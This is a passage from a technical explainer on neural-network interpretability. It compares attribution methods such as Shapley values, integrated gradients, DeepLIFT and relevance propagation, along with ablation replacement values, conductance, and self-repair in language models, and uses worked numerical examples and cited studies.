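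These figures are for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, reaching the same absolute error could take 100 times as many samples. Going through a whole order one feature at a time saves time, because n + 1 runs yield a sample for each of the n features. Grouping features, as with patches and paragraphs, also helps.

### Neurons that have reached a ceiling

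Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a related fault called saturation. Their example amounts to two neurons in sequence:

g = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

h = max(0, 1 − g)

If neither input is negative, h is min(1, x₁ + x₂). When both inputs are 1, either one alone keeps h at 1, so replacing one with 0 doesn't change h, and both get a removal score of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the input added first raises h from 0 to 1, and each input comes first in half of the orderings.

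Computing Shapley values is too slow for an image with thousands of pixels, and gradients are the obvious alternative. After a normal forward pass, a backward pass computes the slope of one chosen number, such as a neuron's activation, with respect to every input. But at (1, 1) the slope of h with respect to each input is also 0, because a small change in either input leaves h at its ceiling.

Gradient times input, the simplest attribution method based on gradients, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the neuron's activation with respect to that feature. For neuron A in the film-review network and the review "slow but funny", it gives +2 for "slow" and −1 for "funny". These add up to A's activation of 1, whereas the prediction differences added up to 0. For h, it gives 0 for both words. The score can also jump when the input barely changes. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues,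 a neuron computes max(0, x − 10). Raising x from 9.99 to 10.01 raises the score from 0 to 10.01, but raises the activation by only 0.01.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Conductance, described earlier, divides the same quantity among the neurons of a layer. If the target is a hidden neuron with activation z, the score of feature i is

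$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial z\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), h rises with a slope of 1 in each input until the halfway point and is flat after that, so each input gets 0.5.

In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass. With 20 steps, the scores for h are 0.45 each, because the step that lands exactly on the corner counts as flat. With 300 steps, they are 0.497. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the right total, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to z(x) − z(x′) and adding steps if they don't.

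DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. The network runs once on the input and once on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. DeepLIFT then replaces the slope of each nonlinear step with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input between the two runs. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the total inside g falls from 1 to −1 while g falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the slope at (1, 1) is 0. Each input accounts for −1 of the change in the total, and therefore for −0.5 of the change in g and +0.5 of the change in h.

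Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also takes one forward and one backward pass. It starts with the target neuron's activation, which it calls relevance, and divides this among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each added to the target's total. Those neurons pass their relevance down in the same way:

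$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{t_j}\,R_j$$

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to neuron j in the layer above, and tⱼ is neuron j's total before negative values become zero. The relevance in each layer adds up to the same amount, which *What is relevant in a text document?* calls the conservation principle. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes an exception for the part that goes to constant terms.

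That exception matters for h because g is 0, so the constant 1 in h = max(0, 1 − g) absorbs all the relevance and the inputs get none. This agrees with the finding, reported by Shrikumar and colleagues, that the original rules give the same results as gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Later versions use different rules for different layers, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises users to justify the rule they choose for each layer.

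### What the faster methods cost

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Take these two networks:

p = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

q = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Networks p and q give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for p but 2 and −1 for q. Giving different scores to networks with identical outputs is a serious fault in a method for explaining outputs, but perhaps less serious for someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at an activation.

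Attribution methods can also disagree about a neuron that needs two inputs at once. If its activation is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while Shapley values give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues think the choice between them is somewhat subjective. For labelling, Shapley values seem clearly better here, because a label based on integrated gradients would leave out one of the two inputs the neuron needs. DeepLIFT's basic rule has the same weakness as integrated gradients, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule called RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

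Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text, although no text corresponds to that vector. A pixel that equals the baseline always scores 0, because the difference between them, xᵢ − xᵢ′, is 0. With a black baseline, black pupils would therefore score 0 even for a neuron that detects pupils.

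One remedy is to average over several baselines. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues averaged over shuffled copies of each sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes two general versions, expected gradients and DeepSHAP, whose running time grows with the number of baselines.

These methods also take more computation than they appear to when there are many neurons. A backward pass gives attributions for only one neuron, whereas a forward pass with a feature removed shows that feature's effect on every neuron. For an image of 196 tokens and a layer of 3,000 neurons, gradient times input takes 3,000 backward passes, while removing each token in turn takes 196 forward passes. Gradients save the most time when there are few neurons and many features.

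### Attribution in transformers

Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers, the networks behind current language models. In a transformer, each position in the text collects information from other positions, using weights called attention. The network computes these weights from the text, so a word can supply information or change which positions the network gets information from.

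Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 times the attention that its position gives to "France", and the word "capital" raises that attention from 0.1 to 0.9, so the activation is 9. A method that holds the attention fixed attributes all 9 to "France" and nothing to "capital", even though removing "capital" would lower the activation from 9 to 1.

*Playing the network backward* describes two ways to handle attention. Conservative propagation and DAVE hold the attention fixed, while AttnLRP also passes relevance through the attention calculation. This does not make AttnLRP much slower. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient times input with changed slopes in the nonlinear parts of the network, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses such a version with a single backward pass.

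*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) found that relevance propagation can disagree with removing one token at a time. One possible reason is that relevance propagation treats attention weights as fixed. The disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong, because removing single tokens misses the importance of words that can substitute for each other, which are common in text.

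Switching from neurons to latents doesn't make attributions stable either. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six attribution methods to the last layer of a language model trained to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. They measured how much attribution scores change when the input changes slightly, so lower is better. Gradient times activation got 5.61 for neurons and 5.63 for latents. The figure fell to 1.62 only when the researchers also trained a second network to combine the methods' scores. They trained that network partly for stability, so the improvement is not strong evidence that its explanations are right.

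### Inputs that never occur

A grey square pasted into a photograph has four sharp edges, and a neuron that detects edges may respond to them. Deleting a word can leave a sentence ungrammatical, and a language model may well have neurons that respond to bad grammar. In both cases, as with the red jacket in the blue sky, the score partly measures how odd the altered input is. Shapley values can make this worse because they combine pieces of unrelated inputs.

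Conditional sampling, which the patch algorithm uses, avoids odd inputs but can underrate predictable features. As an extreme example, suppose a neuron computes h = x₁, and another input, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and both are 1 now.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Removal, conditional sampling | 0 | 0 |
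| Shapley values, marginal sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional sampling | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a neuron outputs the value of x₁, and a second input, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1 equally often, and both are currently 1. Removing x₁ by marginal sampling replaces it with 0 half of the time, so the average activation falls from 1 to 0.5. Conditional sampling never replaces it with 0, because x₂ is still 1, so the activation stays at 1. Conditional Shapley values average each input's contribution over both orders in which the inputs can be added. Whichever input comes first raises the expected activation from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets 0.25, even though x₂ has no connection to the neuron.

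Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue that conditional sampling is a mistake. Their argument rests on the difference between observing something and changing it. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make rain more likely. A network's inputs cause its output, whatever caused those inputs in the outside world. To measure one input's effect, one should therefore set it and leave the others as they would have been anyway, as marginal sampling does.

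Janzing and colleagues were partly criticizing the theory behind SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values. SHAP's creators had defined the values with conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition was wrong, and they warned others against "improving" the program.

Marginal sampling also has a drawback. Suppose training had produced a neuron that computes 11x₁ − 10x₂. Its activation on every real input is the same as before, since x₁ and x₂ are equal. Marginal removal now gives 5.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂, while the conditional Shapley values are still 0.25 each. The marginal scores describe the weights correctly, but they depend entirely on how the neuron would respond to pairs that never occur.

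Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal sampling (which they call interventional) and conditional sampling (observational) depends on the purpose. In their first test, they used a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, and reset each borrower's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by their marginal Shapley values. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change that such a reset causes.

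In their other, more informative test, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each group of similar ones. Conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to genes the model had not picked. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal values suit most attempts to explain a model, while conditional values suit using a model to learn about the world.

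*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, which includes the effect a feature has by changing other features in the world. This requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what, which is usually lacking for pixels or words. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and appears to cite each camp's papers for the other camp's position.

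Marginal sampling is better for finding which inputs a neuron computes its activation from, while conditional sampling is better for finding what a high activation indicates. A label needs some of both kinds of information. In the example, the label "x₂ is present" would be accurate for h on inputs where x₁ and x₂ match, but not where they differ.

Chance in training may determine which of two such inputs a neuron uses. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of closely correlated features can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature. The order of two such features can reverse in half of all training runs. They propose averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This works for a table of loan data but not for a hidden neuron, because the neuron has no counterpart in the other 24 models.

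### Editing instead of covering

Image generators can now change one property of a picture and leave the rest looking natural. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give an editing model a written instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur, and increase the edit's strength step by step. They record a classifier's output at each step and average the size of the change. To test whether chance could explain the result, they shuffle the steps 10,000 times and recompute the average.

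The test used three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Lightening the fur in pictures of dark cats produced an average change per step of 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the other two. For one light-furred dog, darkening the fur reversed the answers of both biased networks.

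The method requires only inputs and outputs, so it would work for a hidden neuron. The edits may change more than the instruction asks for, but a user can at least look at the edited inputs. A more basic limit is that someone has to think of a feature, such as fur colour, before editing it, so editing is better for checking a guess about a neuron than for finding one.

### Can attributions predict what a neuron would do?

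Integrated gradients and Shapley values are popular partly because they provably have desirable properties, such as completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if an output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that such properties single out integrated gradients, but others found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers four corrected versions of the claim.

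Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that these properties do not make the scores useful for predicting what happens when a feature changes. Consider two neurons that have one input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The activation of neuron P rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. That of neuron Q rises to 2 when the input is 0.5 and then falls to 1. Completeness fixes the score at 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. Yet a slight increase in the input raises P and lowers Q. (Removal gives 1 for both as well, so it has the same problem.)

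The general theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. For any behaviour near the present input and any score, there is a network that has both. If someone uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, the accuracy rates they can guarantee for the two cases add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem has two conditions:

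- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range that the question is about.
- The set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

The theorem does not cover a word that is either present or absent, because such an input has only two values. When the word is present, the only possible change is to remove it.

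The theorem concerns the worst case, so real networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods could predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to it would matter at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

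They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the question is whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can shift the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features that may change together takes about 20,000 trials, so this approach works best with only a few candidate features.

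Some later papers respond by dropping completeness. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method designed without it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, keep linearity but drop completeness because they find the usual set of properties too restrictive. They prove that any method with the usual properties stays close to gradient times input when the function is nearly linear. Their alternative defines scores for very simple functions, then adds these to get scores for complicated ones.

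Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, think the problem lies in the range of functions a model could compute. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could do on other inputs. Even gradients are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function, because the slope at one point doesn't limit what the function does at other points. Gradients become informative if the function's steepness and curvature are limited, and Shapley values become informative for decision trees of limited depth.

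Their proofs are about tabular data, but the idea probably carries over to neurons. A neuron in an early layer is a fairly simple function of the input, so a few attributions may reveal a lot about it. For a neuron in a late layer, attributions are more useful as a source of guesses to test on new inputs.

### Which method to use

The passes in this table are for one input, and for one neuron wherever the method includes a backward pass.

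| Purpose | Method | Network passes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what happens when one part is missing | Removal, with realistic replacements where possible | One forward pass per feature and replacement | Scores of 0 for features that can stand in for each other |
| Find which inputs a neuron computes with | Shapley values, marginal sampling | Two forward passes per sample, often 1,000 or more samples per feature | Dependence on inputs that never occur |
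| Find what an activation is a sign of | Shapley values, conditional sampling | The same, plus a model of the data | Credit for inputs that have no effect on the neuron |
| Get a quick first impression | Gradient times input | One forward, one backward | Scores of 0 at a ceiling |
| Score many pixels for a neuron at its ceiling | Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Dependence on the baseline |
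| Do the same with less computing | DeepLIFT | Two forward, one backward | Different scores for equivalent networks |
| Score the words in a long text | Relevance propagation with rules for attention | One forward, one backward | Results that vary with the rules |
| Predict the effect of a small change | Trying the change | One forward pass per trial | Rapid growth in trials when several features change together |
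| Check a guess about a visible property | Gradual editing with an image generator | One forward pass per edited picture | Edits that change something else as well |

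## Measuring what a neuron adds to the output

Input attribution measures how input features affect a neuron's activation. The neuron's effect on the output requires a separate measurement, because activation is a poor guide to it. A very active neuron may have a small weight to the next layer, feed a unit that is already at its maximum, or take the same high value on every input. It may also lower the output, as neuron A did in the film-review network.

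Melander and colleagues compared activations with contributions in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations. They then looked for groups of channels that contribute together, and deleted the leading channels of the group most closely tied to a category. For "black widow", deleting a small share of the channels removed most of the network's ability to recognise the spider and left its recognition of other categories largely intact. They had to delete more channels to get the same effect when the groups were based on activations.

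### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablation directly measures a neuron's contribution by overwriting its activation, running the rest of the network, and subtracting the new output from the original. The result depends on the replacement value, as it does when replacing pixels.

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 6 on the 10% of pictures that show a dog and 5 on the rest. Its weight to the output is 0.2, and its mean activation is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1.

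| Replacement value | Contribution, dog | Contribution, no dog |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| The mean, 5.1 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Values from random other pictures, averaged | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| The value from the same picture with the dog edited out | 0.2 | 0 |

Zeroing the neuron makes it seem to matter for every picture, and only slightly more for dogs. Most of that effect comes from the resting level of 5, which acts as a constant and carries no information about the picture. A ranking based on zeroing would therefore place this neuron high even for a photograph of a car. Replacing the activation with its mean removes the constant and shows the link to dogs. The choice between zero and the mean matters much less for a unit that is usually at zero, as most latents are, because its mean is also close to zero.

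*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value to a model, with no reason to be neutral. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can also give relevant components downstream inputs unlike any they normally receive. When its researchers cut a model down, they had to keep more components to preserve its performance if they zeroed the removed ones than if they replaced them with their mean values.

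The mean also has a weakness, because it can be a value the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half, its mean is 5. The example doesn't show this problem because the output there is a linear function of the neuron. Values from other inputs do occur, but they may not fit the rest of the picture, as when a picture of a car is combined with the activation for a dog. Editing the dog out avoids both problems but requires a suitable counterpart for every input.

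Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the activation conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or put it in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion measures the unit's importance. To reduce spoofing, they search for the single constant that does the least harm on average:

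$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\,h=a),\;M(x)\bigr)$$

M(x) is the model's ordinary output, M(x; h = a) is its output with the unit held at a, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart they are. For the dog neuron and a squared loss, the best constant is the mean, 5.1. No constant carries information about the particular input, so any loss from using zero or the mean beyond that of the best constant must be due to spoofing.

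One test of this method used GPT-2 Small and sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. It ablated whole attention heads (the parallel units that carry information between positions in a text) and MLP blocks instead of neurons. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant, meaning the one that does the least harm, did 11% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using random values from other inputs. So on this task, most of the harm measured by zeroing came from using zero as the replacement. Finding the best constant takes some training for each unit, and the result holds only for the chosen task.

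Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each input with a partner that differs only in the property of interest. If the neuron's activation is a on the input and a′ on the partner, a replacement value v has the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2},\quad \Delta=a'-a$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. For the dog neuron, a is 6 and a′ is 5, so setting the neuron to its mean is a dose of −0.8 and setting it to zero is a dose of −11. Zeroing therefore changes the neuron far more than removing the dog would. The dose from zeroing also varies between pairs and is largest where the neuron hardly distinguishes the two inputs, so an average over many zeroed inputs mixes interventions of very different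 strengths.

### The cheap approximation

Each neuron needs its own forward pass, for each input. For the 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 86,016 runs for a single piece of text. A gradient is much cheaper here, because one backward pass from an output gives the slope with respect to every neuron at once. (With input attribution, the advantage went the other way, since each neuron was a separate target.)

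The usual approximation is activation times gradient, h × ∂y/∂h, where h is the neuron's activation and y is the output. For the dog neuron, this gives 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, the same result as setting the neuron to zero. For replacement with another value h₀, the approximation is (h − h₀) × ∂y/∂h, which gives 0.18 when h₀ is the mean activation.

Both scores are exact when the output is a straight-line function of the neuron, but can be badly wrong when it isn't. Suppose y = max(0, h − 1) and h is 1.01. Zeroing the neuron lowers y by only 0.01, but activation times gradient is 1.01. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which h = 2x, y = min(h, 1) and x = 1. The input affects y only through the neuron, yet the neuron's score is 0 because y is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero. (The paper prints max instead of min, but max would not cap y.) Melander and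 colleagues found the scores noisy when computed at a single point, and used integrated gradients instead.

### Deriving conductance

Conductance, which appeared earlier as the share of an input's effect that passes through a neuron, applies the same remedy to hidden neurons. It starts from the integrated gradients of the output F, which add up the output's slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If the input can reach the output only through the neurons h₁, h₂, … of one layer, the chain rule splits this slope into one term for each neuron:

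$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding up these terms along the line gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\sum_j (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_j\mathrm{Cond}_i^{h_j}(x)$$

Each term is the conductance of input i through neuron j, so a word's conductances across the layer add up to the word's whole score. Adding up over the words as well gives the total change in output, because the integrated gradients of all inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′):

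$$\sum_j\sum_i\mathrm{Cond}_i^{h_j}(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The condition about reaching the output matters for transformers because information can bypass the MLP neurons of any one layer. The sum is therefore correct only if it includes the contribution from the information that bypasses them.

If one wants only the neuron's total, the inputs drop out:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h}(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

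Conductance multiplies each small change in the neuron's activation by the output's slope at that point, so a resting level shared by the baseline and the input has no effect. If the dog neuron is also at 5 for a blank picture, its conductance is 0.2 for a dog and 0 for a car.

The measures differ when the output reaches a ceiling. In another invented example, two neurons, h₁ and h₂, rise together from 0 to 4 along the path, and the output is min(6, h₁ + 2h₂). The output reaches 6 halfway, when both neurons are at 2, and stays there.

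| Measure | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing one neuron | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Only the conductances add up to the full output of 6. However, they don't predict the effect of removing a neuron, since removing h₁ leaves the output unchanged.

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these measures with ablation in two networks. For each of 100 photographs, they switched off the ten channels that a measure ranked highest in an Inception image classifier, one at a time. They made a similar comparison with 100 sentences and a network that scores reviews. The table gives the average correlation between each measure and the fall in the output.

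| Measure | Photographs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence (the averaged slope alone) | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation times gradient came first, which Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute to the test, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. This is a fair explanation, but it also means that the test can't show conductance to be better. Their other test is more useful for that comparison. They used some photographs to select channels, then trained a simple classifier to sort other photographs into five categories from those channels alone. With five channels, the classifier was right 69% of the time when conductance had chosen them, 57% with activation times gradient and 47% with activation. With twenty channels, conductance and activation times gradient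 were close, at 88% and 84%.

They also found that switching off an average of 3.7 channels out of 5,484 was enough to change the image network's answer. The review network's output depended on many more neurons, but conductance still helped to interpret some of them. The researchers picked three neurons through which the phrase "not good" had a large effect on the score of "this is not good", then searched about 4,000 other sentences for those in which the same neurons had high conductance. All but a few of these contained a negation or played something down.

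### When other neurons make up for the loss

Ablation can understate a neuron's importance because other neurons may make up for the missing one, leaving the output almost unchanged. No choice of replacement value fully removes this problem. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated an attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching units off at random.

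Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model compensate when a single attention head is ablated. Each head adds its output to a running total, which the model converts at the end into a score for each possible next word, so one can calculate how much the head directly adds to the correct word's score. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The paper found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from word to word for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's missing contribution, so the model did better without the head.

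Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the scores, a language model divides the running total by its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest makes the total smaller, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the remainder grows by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. They also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components add. These neurons cancel less when the head's contribution is missing.

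Ahmad and colleagues argue that the cancelling neurons account for most of the apparent repair, and that no neuron is compensating for the deletion. In a hypothetical example, one neuron adds 3 to the score for "true", and a later neuron that reads the first subtracts 1 whenever the first is active. Deleting the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3. The loss looks partly repaired, even though the later neuron still responds to its input in the same way.

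Researchers tested whether some later units switch on only after earlier neurons are damaged. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the dose given to those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, which they had picked from the models' weights alone. If a unit switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those units worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

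Ahmad and colleagues found that the division by overall size explained at most 4.5% of the change, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different units, tasks and ways of intervening. Ahmad and colleagues used only one task, and they chose their 81 units because the words those units promote or suppress relate to truth. Their account is convincing for that task, but it is still unclear how much of the compensation in other settings works this way.

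Whether the fall that remains after compensation counts as the neuron's contribution depends on the purpose. It is the right measure for someone who plans to delete the neuron, but someone who wants to know what the neuron was doing needs its direct effect, and may have to ablate the components that compensate for it as well. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons for words after "an" that showed a noticeable effect only when ablated together.

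### Do the scores predict measured effects?

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether results can be trusted when several approximations agree on them, using latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, small classifiers that read the latents, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. One probe was linear. The other had a hidden layer of 32 neurons and read 116 latents, chosen because they were active on at least 5% of sentences and had some weight in the linear probe.

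The latents were scored with three methods: SHAP's approximation to Shapley values, integrated gradients, and gradient times input. For the non-linear probe, the rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical, so their agreement there is uninformative.

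The researchers measured each latent's actual effect by raising its activation slightly at the last word of a sentence and recording how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They used this method instead of ablation for the main comparison, which tested whether the scores predicted the effect's size and direction.

| Probe and score | Rank correlation with size | Rank correlation with direction |
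|---|---|---|
| Linear: all three methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: the probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Non-linear: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Non-linear: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Non-linear: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The asterisks mark results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, but even these are fragile. When the researchers raised the latents at every word instead of only the last, no result was significant for the non-linear probe. When they repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 latents, no result remained significant after correction for either probe.

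The methods agreed with each other far more than with the measured effects. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it may seem, because their scores explain the probes, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. A perfect explanation of a probe could still fail to predict what the language model does.

The way the scores are calculated also partly explains the result on direction. For the linear probe, a latent's averaged score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation on the test sentences and its mean activation on 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of review, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly due to chance. The probe's plain weights avoid this problem, which is probably why they predicted direction and the supposedly better methods didn't. The non-linear probe's averaged scores are likely to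 have a similar problem.

SHAP scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of ablation effects better than averaged scores did, though still weakly. Among the latents active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores had an average rank correlation with direction of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the non-linear one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. Sentence scores also predicted the size of the effects far better across all latents, but mostly because they reflect which latents are active, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Among active latents, the averaged scores predicted size better for the non-linear probe, 0.37 against 0.08.

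The researchers then edited sentences in known ways, adding a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to 100 neutral sentences and deleting the only emotive word from 100 others. A good method should give higher scores to the latents whose activations changed than to the rest. They measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen changed latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. If the changed latents score 5, 4 and 1 and the unchanged ones score 3 and 2, the changed latent scores higher in four of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

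For added sentiment, sentence-level SHAP scored 0.792 and the probe's weights scored 0.610. For deleted sentiment, SHAP scored 0.520 and no method did better, although GPT-2's preference between the two words shifted in the right direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. The position of the edit may matter just as much, because they read the latents at the end of each sentence, which is right after the added word, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

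This result shows that methods can agree and still give wrong scores. It covers only one layer, one set of latents and one task in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, so it can't establish how often attribution fails in other models or that attribution generally misses deletions.

### Learning which units to keep

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) instead trains the scores on the outcomes of the ablations. It gives every unit an adjustable score s, and each training step goes as follows.

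1. Choose at random how many units to keep, k, and an input with a partner that calls for a different answer.
2. Turn each score into a weight between 0 and 1, α = σ(s + c), where σ is an S-shaped function and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k.
3. Replace each unit's activation with α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on the partner.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

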